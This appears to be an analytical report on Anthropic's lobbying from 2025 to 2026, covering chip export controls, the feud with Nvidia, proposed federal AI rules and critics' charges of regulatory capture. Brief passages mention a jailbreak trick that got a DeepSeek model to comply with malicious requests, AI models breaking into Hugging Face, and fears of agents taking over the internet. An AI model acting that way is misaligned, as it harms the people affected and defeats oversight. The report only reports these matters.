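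After the Diffusion Rule ended, Anthropic focused on China. In December 2025 Chhabra urged senators to oppose selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, whoever made them, and to tighten controls on chipmaking machines. He also wanted the government to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. Six days later Trump allowed the H200 sales, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

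Anthropic has not softened its position since. In June 2026 Amodei backed two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a good first step toward tighter controls, and proposed that democracies share chips and chipmaking machines with each other while denying them to adversaries. Axios listed export controls among the company's main lobbying subjects that spring. In early December, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* reported that Amodei still opposed selling China powerful chips or the machines to make them.

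### National security and safety

Anthropic first defended export controls on national security grounds. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 several American companies would have the millions of chips needed for very powerful AI. He argued that if China had them too, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. If it didn't, the United States and its allies would be the only ones with the most powerful AI, at least for a while. Amodei thought they might make that lead last by using AI to build better AI.

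The safety argument for export controls is that a lead over China gives American developers time to be careful. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, warned that in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments might avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. The company thought tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That autumn, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, which made the argument more important because American companies can slow down at less risk if their Chinese competitors are far behind.

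Anthropic's evidence about Chinese developers supports this argument. The company reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government center also found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but they don't show that American companies would use a lead to be careful.

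The security and safety arguments can call for opposite uses of the same lead. Suppose American labs are 18 months ahead. The security argument implies that they should protect all 18 months, perhaps by using AI to speed up their research. Under the safety argument, they might spend six months on testing and accept a 12-month lead. In 2025 Amodei saw AI that builds better AI as a way to make the American lead permanent, but by November 2026 he wanted waiting periods to slow that process down. The two views are consistent if he thinks the lead is large enough, but a company that always finds the lead too small to give any of it up is relying on the security argument alone.

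Controls could also make cooperation on safety harder, because a government that thinks its rival is trying to hold it back has less reason to trust the rival's safety proposals. Anthropic, by contrast, expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. After Amodei called for more restrictions in September 2026, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article by the state newspaper Global Times carried on People's Daily Online, quoted an expert who called his claims "hostile" and "groundless".

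### What Anthropic stood to gain and lose

Export controls could help Anthropic because they weaken Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. Anthropic openly described the second benefit in its 2025 submission, writing that shortages limited the computing power available to American labs and that there wouldn't be enough chips and electrical equipment to build at home and overseas at the same time. It praised the Diffusion Rule for ensuring that construction would happen in America and "by American firms".

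Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20 chips, worth $16 billion, before the license requirement stopped the sales. Some of the factory capacity for those chips could instead have gone to products for American customers. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of those products would have reached Anthropic, which also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon.

The clearest cost came from Anthropic's own sales policy. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, published on 4 September 2025, barred customers more than 50% owned by companies from China and other restricted countries, even if they operated elsewhere. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies it might affect. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

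| Effect on Anthropic | Gain or cost | Best available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker Chinese competitors | Gain | A lead of 12 to 24 months, by Anthropic's estimate, instead of at least several months |
| More chips for American buyers | Gain | $16 billion of blocked H20 orders, of which Anthropic's share is unknown |
| Lost sales to Chinese-owned customers | Cost | Low hundreds of millions of dollars |
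| Friction with Nvidia | Cost | No known financial loss |
| Fewer foreign partners | Cost | No public estimate |

If the lost sales were $300 million a year, they were about 4% of the revenue run rate Anthropic reported that October, and the company was growing fast enough to make up the loss in about two weeks. It was a small sacrifice, and the executive who estimated it had a reason to make it look large.

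Anthropic's savings on chips could easily be as big as its lost sales. In November 2025 it promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. If export controls had made that computing 1% cheaper, Anthropic would have saved $300 million over the life of the contract. This is only an illustration, since the price may have been fixed and the controls may not have changed it. But it shows that the lost sales are too small to prove that the controls cost Anthropic more than they earned it.

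The ban on Chinese-owned customers also protected Anthropic's products. Chinese labs can train their models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic gave this as one reason for the ban. Another was to stop Chinese companies from using Claude to compete with American and allied ones. In his testimony, Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider similar limits for the whole AI sector. Those limits would close a security gap, because a barred company could otherwise switch to another American model. They would also take the same customers away from Anthropic's competitors.

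The loss of foreign partners is the hardest drawback to measure. Limits on chips in 150 countries would have restricted where Anthropic could rent computing power, and Albergotti reported that White House staff resented the opposition to the Gulf deal. But Chhabra expected a shared safety framework among allies to produce "a stronger preference for transparent American AI models". Anthropic could therefore gain customers in allied countries while losing potential partners elsewhere.

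### The dispute with Nvidia

Nvidia attacked Anthropic's April 2025 submission within days. Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* that an Nvidia spokesperson ridiculed Anthropic's examples of processors smuggled in fake baby bumps and packed with live lobsters. The company also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied, "National security is bigger than the interest of any single company", and said that smuggling was well documented.

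The cases in Anthropic's footnotes partly support both companies. The baby bump case involved about 200 Intel processors for ordinary computers, which have little to do with AI, but the lobster case did involve Nvidia graphics chips. Anthropic also cited an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China, or about $226 each. An H100 cost more than $23,000 by Anthropic's own figures, so those can't have been top AI chips. Anthropic's footnotes also included a more relevant case in Singapore, where it said prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

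Nvidia had a much larger and more direct interest in the rules than Anthropic did. In May 2025 it recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory it could no longer sell, Fortune (2025) reported. That week Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, criticized the policy for assuming that China couldn't make AI chips. He had already called export controls "a failure", according to *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025).

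Huang argues that American chips keep China dependent on American technology, while a ban gives a protected market to Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. The argument could be right even though Nvidia profits from it. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy more from Huawei, which can use the money to improve its products. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before the controls. Its 2026 paper cited a forecast, based on the companies' plans, that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia that year and 2% the next. If that forecast holds, Huawei can't make up for the missing Nvidia chips soon.

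Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed close to American ones. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to loopholes and distillation, which may be right but weakens the claim that chip controls alone can secure a long lead.

On 18 November 2025 Nvidia became Anthropic's partner and agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, as reported in NewsNation's *Microsoft partners with Anthropic and Nvidia in cloud infrastructure deal*. Anthropic (2025) said that it and Nvidia would also work together on technology for the first time. Anthropic continued to oppose chip sales to China after the deal. Chhabra testified to the Senate against H200 sales two weeks later, and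 in January 2026 Amodei told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that selling such chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

Huang called the comparison "lunacy" that April, according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. Digital Today quoted him as saying that chips are not enriched uranium and that China can develop them on its own. He was right that the analogy was exaggerated, since most AI chips do ordinary commercial work. But $16 billion of Chinese orders for the H20 cast doubt on his claim that China can easily do without American chips.

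### Telling the motives apart

Controls on chips for China have support from experts who have no products to sell. CNAS (2025), a Washington defense think tank, told the Commerce Department that computing power was America's "most defensible advantage" in AI and urged it to crack down on chip smuggling. The Diffusion Rule divided experts more. Brookings argued that its "byzantine" limits on the middle tier of countries would make computing power scarce around the world. Anthropic supported both policies, but its commercial interest was more obvious in the Diffusion Rule, which would have steered data center construction toward American companies.

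American companies mostly took the side that suited their business. Nvidia sells chips abroad and opposed the rule. Oracle (2025), which rents out computing power around the world, called it "incomprehensible and unworkable", although it added that American industry didn't oppose stronger controls in general. Anthropic, which buys computing power and doesn't sell chips, backed the rule. This pattern fits a commercial motive but doesn't rule out sincere concern, because Anthropic would have supported the rule in either case.

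OpenAI is a better comparison, since it also trains frontier models and needs the same scarce chips. RTÉ noted that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China. Anthropic said it went further than any other frontier company by barring Chinese-owned customers outside China as well. The two labs had similar incentives but chose different policies, and the one that lobbied harder for controls also gave up more sales. This counts in Anthropic's favor, but only to a limited extent because those sales were small.

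Chinese models that anyone can download compete directly with Claude, so a US ban on them might help Anthropic more than further chip controls would. Anthropic's position on a ban is therefore a clearer test of its motives. In July 2026 some in the industry accused the company of pushing the government toward such restrictions. *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amodei denied having lobbied for a ban. If he was telling the truth, Anthropic did not seek a policy that could have greatly helped its business. Federal lobbying reports don't record positions, so outsiders can't confirm his denial.

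The government's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's own models are a weak test of the company's motives. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) reports that the administration blocked foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling security weaknesses. Anthropic complied and sent staff to meet White House officials, as a company with any of the three motives probably would have. Anthropic had also asked for controls on some model weights a year earlier, so it had already accepted the principle.

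The best evidence of Anthropic's motives would come from a choice between security and sales. If China agreed to strict, verifiable limits on dangerous AI in return for American chips, a company worried mainly about catastrophe or military dominance would have to take the offer seriously. One worried mainly about Chinese competitors would oppose it, because the limits might make the world safer but leave the company with stronger rivals. Anthropic supports safety talks with China but has not said what it would trade for an agreement.

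### How reporters covered the chip dispute

Reporters usually treated Anthropic's position as a security question. In January 2025, 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* questioned whether American military use of AI was any better than China's, but didn't discuss Anthropic's commercial interest. NBC DFW carried a CNBC report that gave Amodei's case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) explained the ban on Chinese-owned customers in the company's terms. Semafor's item on the ban was more useful because it gave the cost. However, it wrongly described the ban as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, where OpenAI's products were already unavailable.

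Nvidia's involvement turned some of the coverage into a business story. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* put the insults in its headline. After Davos, Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) focused on national security, and Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) mentioned in passing that Nvidia was a major investor. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) opened with how unusual it was for a company to rebuke an investor, while TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea* described a billion-dollar alliance in trouble.

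| Article | Date | Label | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | January 2025 | Company's reason only | Security |
| NBC DFW | January 2025 | Company's reason only | Security |
| Nolan, Fortune | May 2025 | Charge and denial | Business rivalry |
| TechRepublic | May 2025 | Charge and denial | Business rivalry |
| Bloomberg | September 2025 | Company's reason only | Security |
| Semafor | September 2025 | Company's reason only | Security |
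| Bloomberg | January 2026 | Company's reason only | Security |
| Semafor | January 2026 | Company's reason only | Security |
| eWeek | January 2026 | Company's reason only | Business rivalry |
| TechRadar | January 2026 | Company's reason only | Business rivalry |
| Sherwood News | May 2026 | Company's reason only | Security |
| ChinaTechNews | July 2026 | Charge and denial | Business rivalry |
| Chen, DIGITIMES | July 2026 | Charge and denial | Security |
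| People's Daily Online | September 2026 | Charge and denial | Business rivalry |

No article in the table treated the controls mainly as a question of AI safety. Sherwood News came closest, mentioning safety alongside mass surveillance in its summary of Anthropic's May paper. The press's focus on security followed Anthropic's own emphasis, since the company had argued for the controls in 2025 almost entirely in terms of American leadership.

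None of the fourteen fits *interest examined*. Nolan pointed out that tighter controls could reduce Nvidia's revenue, which helped readers judge the attack on Anthropic. But she didn't mention that Anthropic's submission described a shortage of chips for American labs, the best evidence for Nvidia's accusation. Albergotti gave a different commercial explanation in his May 2025 story, in a section marked as his own view. He suggested that opposing the administration might help Anthropic recruit researchers who saw it as principled, and put it in a better position under the next president.

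## Binding federal rules, political spending and the stock market listing in 2026

Unlike chip controls, which mostly restrict other companies, the federal rules that Anthropic proposed during 2026 would also restrict Anthropic. Amodei asked for stricter rules in June, September and November. The only move toward looser rules was the leaked October draft, which was weaker than the June proposals.

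### June: testing, and the power to block a model

In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wanted a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft as safe. Under his proposal, qualified outside testers would check each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a dangerous model.

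The framework published with Amodei's essay in June covered models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. It applied only to developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A new lab avoids SB 53's heavier duties until it has revenue, but the framework would cover a lab that had raised several billion dollars and sold nothing. Sacks's complaint about regulation and startups therefore applies more strongly to the framework than to SB 53, although a lab that well funded could afford the tests. The framework's penalties would favor large companies less, because they would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, while SB 53's are capped at $1 million.

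In June, mandatory testing would probably have affected Anthropic more than its rivals. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, so Anthropic's models were among the most likely to fail a cybersecurity test. Two days after publishing the framework, Anthropic suspended its newest models because the government had restricted them. The proposed law would have given the company some protection in such cases, because Amodei wanted it to include safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

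### September: a slowdown

In June Amodei had written that stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble material for nuclear weapons, but that lawmakers shouldn't act ahead of the danger. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down, and his essay gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared a worse version of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

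Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China. He acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, since antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to hold back products.

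Karpf judged that Anthropic was then winning the AI race. It was beating OpenAI and had made a profit two quarters in a row. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Whether the leading company would keep its advantage depends on which developers slow down.

If Anthropic is four months ahead of a rival and both companies halve their speed, the rival needs eight months to reach the point where Anthropic is today. This would protect Anthropic's position by making its lead last twice as long. If only Anthropic halves its speed, the rival gets there in four months, and Anthropic's lead shrinks to two months' worth of normal progress. In August Amodei had said he preferred to slow only the most advanced models, which is closer to the second case. The September essay's step on coordination would allow either.

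### November: five elements

On 30 November Amodei turned these ideas into an outline for legislation that went further than the June proposal. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that it would let the government stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. Outside testers would need a government license, which the October draft did not require. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quoted a passage in which Amodei left states free to go further than Congress in most areas and kept the June condition that companies could still face lawsuits.

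| Element | What Amodei proposed | Would it bind Anthropic more than its rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | About the same, though Anthropic already publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or licensed testers, with a government power to block models | More, while it has the most capable models and a hostile administration |
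| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff with roughly the access of employees | Less, because it already has them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | For example, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one | More, because AI-assisted research is central to its business plan |
| Pacing | A limit on how fast the whole industry's models improve | Less if every company slows equally, more if only the leaders do |

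The speed limit is the most specific of the five. During the wait, a company could sell a new model, which would let a new lab earn money, but could not use it to help develop the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

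Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of the wait. They found that it would still delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by only 126 days, or about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two".

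Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself, which amounts to a delay of 37 days in Gould and Bostock's model. Häggström (2026) was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the only safe choice was to stop. After reading the new essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

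Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay probably set Anthropic back more than the 14-day wait, since it held up a whole model, but only the company knows how ready the model was in November.

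Two of the five elements on this list would probably bind Anthropic most, so a company that wanted to burden its rivals and spare itself would not have chosen it. The list gives more support to critics who think Anthropic's proposals are too weak. The one numerical element would slow the company by a few months, and Anthropic voluntarily accepted less than a quarter of it.

### Political donations and lobbying

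Anthropic's political spending grew along with its policy requests. Its $20 million gift to Public First in February 2026 was 16% of the $125 million that Leading the Future planned to spend on the other side. A second gift in July raised Anthropic's total to about a third of that amount. Together, the gifts were roughly six times the $6.6 million or so that Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying in the eighteen months to June 2026.

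These sums are large in politics but small for Anthropic, which took in $40 million about every five and a half hours at its August run rate of $65 billion a year. The donations are therefore weak evidence of how much Anthropic would give up for safety. They are better evidence of what it wants, because Anthropic can't control how strict Public First's candidates will be in office, and a company that wanted weak laws would have had a safer use for the money.

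Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Newsweek that voters had signaled that they were unhappy about AI. Nobody has shown how much Public First contributed to the result.

Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expected the Trump administration to veto any AI law the Democrats passed. If he is right, Amodei could ask for strict rules in November with little risk of having to obey them soon. Asking for rules that are unlikely to pass is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept them, so its voluntary delays deserve more weight, even though they are smaller steps.

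### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic had gone public eleven days before the November essay. Its shares sold for $83 in the offering and fell below that the following week. On the morning of 30 November, when Amodei announced the waiting period and the training delay, they rose about 8% to $98.85. Investors evidently didn't see the announcement as a disaster, although a lot of other news also affects a single morning's price.

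Shareholders could lose from a slowdown and gain from rules that keep competitors out. In a rough calculation, if a 60-day waiting period delayed all of Anthropic's future profits by 126 days and investors discounted those profits at 10% a year, the company would be worth about 3.2% less, a loss of $57 billion at its first-day value of $1.75 trillion. Shareholders would break even if the same rules discouraged enough competitors to raise Anthropic's expected profits by about 3.3%. Nobody knows whether the rules would have an effect of that size, so outsiders can't say whether the November plan would make shareholders richer or poorer.

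The calculation also shows why the listing matters for lobbying. A small change to the wording of a federal law could be worth tens of billions of dollars to people who can sell their shares if they dislike the company's position. That gives Anthropic's managers a new reason to prefer limits that apply to everyone and to be wary of limits that apply only to Anthropic. The Straits Times, which carried a Reuters report, made this connection when it noted that the 14-day wait fell short of Amodei's own recommendation and attributed the gap to pressure from investors to release models quickly. Another explanation, which doesn't depend on shareholders, is that a company that waits falls behind its rivals unless a law makes them wait too.

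Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but wrote that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic was reportedly preparing to tell investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion.

Amodei answered in the November essay that Anthropic can influence other companies more if it is ahead of them, though he admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. An offering that raised about $81 billion helps the company stay ahead, so it fits his account of the mission and commercial ambition equally well. But his argument could justify almost any step that kept Anthropic in the lead.

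### The critics' reasoning

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his explanation, which was more specific than the one he gave in 2025. He wrote that the rules would impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

The objection depends on who the law would cover. Under the June thresholds, a business that adapted a model for its own use would be exempt unless it earned more than $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Amodei's November outline was also aimed at frontier developers, but he published no bill, so Sacks could still be right about the final text. VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and strip of safeguards.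 If legislators acted on that worry, the cost to small businesses would grow, but the pressure would come from the advocates.

Several conservative writers thought the rules would shut out competition. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that stricter rules would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asked who would benefit most from the rules Amodei wanted. The Alpena News' September column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gave the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years.

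The example is a good warning, but Amodei chose a different agency, the FAA, as his model. The board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, while the FAA checks whether aircraft are safe and has no power to protect an airline from competition. An AI regulator that could block models might drift toward the board's role if the law let it consider anything besides safety. The June proposal would make that harder because it limited the blocking power to the four named dangers.

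Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that "regulatory capture" was the wrong term because an industry captures a regulator that already exists, whereas here big companies originated the regulations. Writers on the left had a similar worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying AI needed no regulation, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah wants government to write the rules, while the conservative critics, who make nearly the same accusation, mostly want fewer rules. The accusation, even if true, therefore doesn't settle whether to pass a law.

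Karpf made the most detailed objection, asking who would pay the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there, and evaluators earning the same would depend on money from Anthropic's funders. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, do their job only because the government requires it.

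The last point is weaker than it looks, because in the same essay Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and the November outline would make them a legal requirement. For the same reason, Karpf was wrong to say that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. The question of who pays the evaluators remains, since a law that requires them can still let the company choose and fund them, as the October draft did.

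Other critics doubted the warnings themselves. Coulter (2026), in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, argued that AI companies benefit from alarm about AI. An earlier article in The New Republic explained that they might benefit because, if only Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman understand these powerful systems, nobody else can know how to regulate them. Sacks went further and suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

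Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives two months before it sold shares to the public, which would be a strange thing for the company to arrange. The alarm also did political damage. By late October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Washington had begun to lose patience with AI leaders and to treat them as a political liability. Warnings are a risky form of advertising, though they may still attract customers and investors who take them as proof that the product is powerful.

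### Why rivals agreed

OpenAI and Google had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In September 2026, Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown within hours of it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported its direction. On 29 September the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's sequel, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global agreement to keep humans in control, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation".

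Their support counts against Sacks's charge in its original form, since rivals would have objected to rules designed to hurt them. It fits better with a cartel, in which competitors agree to limit what they sell so that they all earn more. If every lab trained new models less often, each would spend less on computing power and could sell its current model for longer. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a September column also carried by The Patriot Post, told the labs to stop pretending that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, likewise called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

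The executives would have agreed in the same way if they were simply frightened, or if those who were behind wanted the leader to slow down. Amodei's call for a law doesn't show which explanation is right. He argued that voluntary promises are not enough because a single company's defection could endanger the public. One member who cheats can also ruin a cartel, so its members would also welcome a government that punished cheats.

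The rest of the November plan is harder to explain as a cartel. If Congress sets the waiting period, the companies need no private agreement and no antitrust exemption. A cartel would have little use for outside staff who report on its members, and no use for full liability when its products hurt people. It would also want to keep newcomers out, but Amodei says he wants companies that are behind to catch up.

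The rivals also endorsed something vaguer than Amodei's proposals. VandeHei and Allen quote none of them backing the 60-to-90-day wait, mandatory evaluators or the government's power to stop training. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A company gives up almost nothing by supporting the general idea, and eleven weeks after the September essay Congress had passed no law. The rivals' letters on the first bill that contains a waiting period will be much better evidence of whether they are acting as a cartel, because a cartel would back the delay and oppose the evaluators.

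### How the press covered the essays

Only three news reports on the autumn proposals dealt closely enough with Anthropic's position to label.

| News report | Date | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hallas, Washington Examiner | September 2026 | Charge and denial |
| Stanton, Newsweek | November 2026 | Company's reason only |
| The Straits Times, from Reuters | November 2026 | Interest examined |

The Reuters report is a narrow case of *interest examined*. Reuters compared the wait Anthropic adopted with the one Amodei recommended, gave a commercial explanation for the difference and included the share price. It did not estimate what either wait would cost the company. Newsweek gave the clearest account of the five elements and interviewed two professors, but focused on whether the new Congress would act.

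Opinion writers discussed Anthropic's motives far more. The table counts the September column once, although two outlets carried it. It includes VandeHei and Allen's article because Axios labels it a column and it ends by suggesting that readers should perhaps believe the companies.

| Main argument | Opinion pieces | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings or the rules serve the AI companies, or the companies have too much say over the rules | The New Republic, Coulter, Noah, Karpf, The Alpena News, Carney, Washington Examiner, Hanley and Rao, The Patriot Post | 9 |
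| Anthropic's plans are too weak | Häggström, Gould and Bostock, Mowshowitz | 3 |
| The companies' warnings may deserve belief | VandeHei and Allen | 1 |
| The plan has little support outside Anthropic | Terry | 1 |

Most of the nine pieces in the first row treat Anthropic and OpenAI as having the same interests, so they don't address which company a given rule would hurt more. Karpf came closest, noting that Anthropic had already adopted the testing and auditing it wanted for everyone. Of the three pieces that called the plans too weak, only Gould and Bostock's was based on a calculation of the waiting period's effect.
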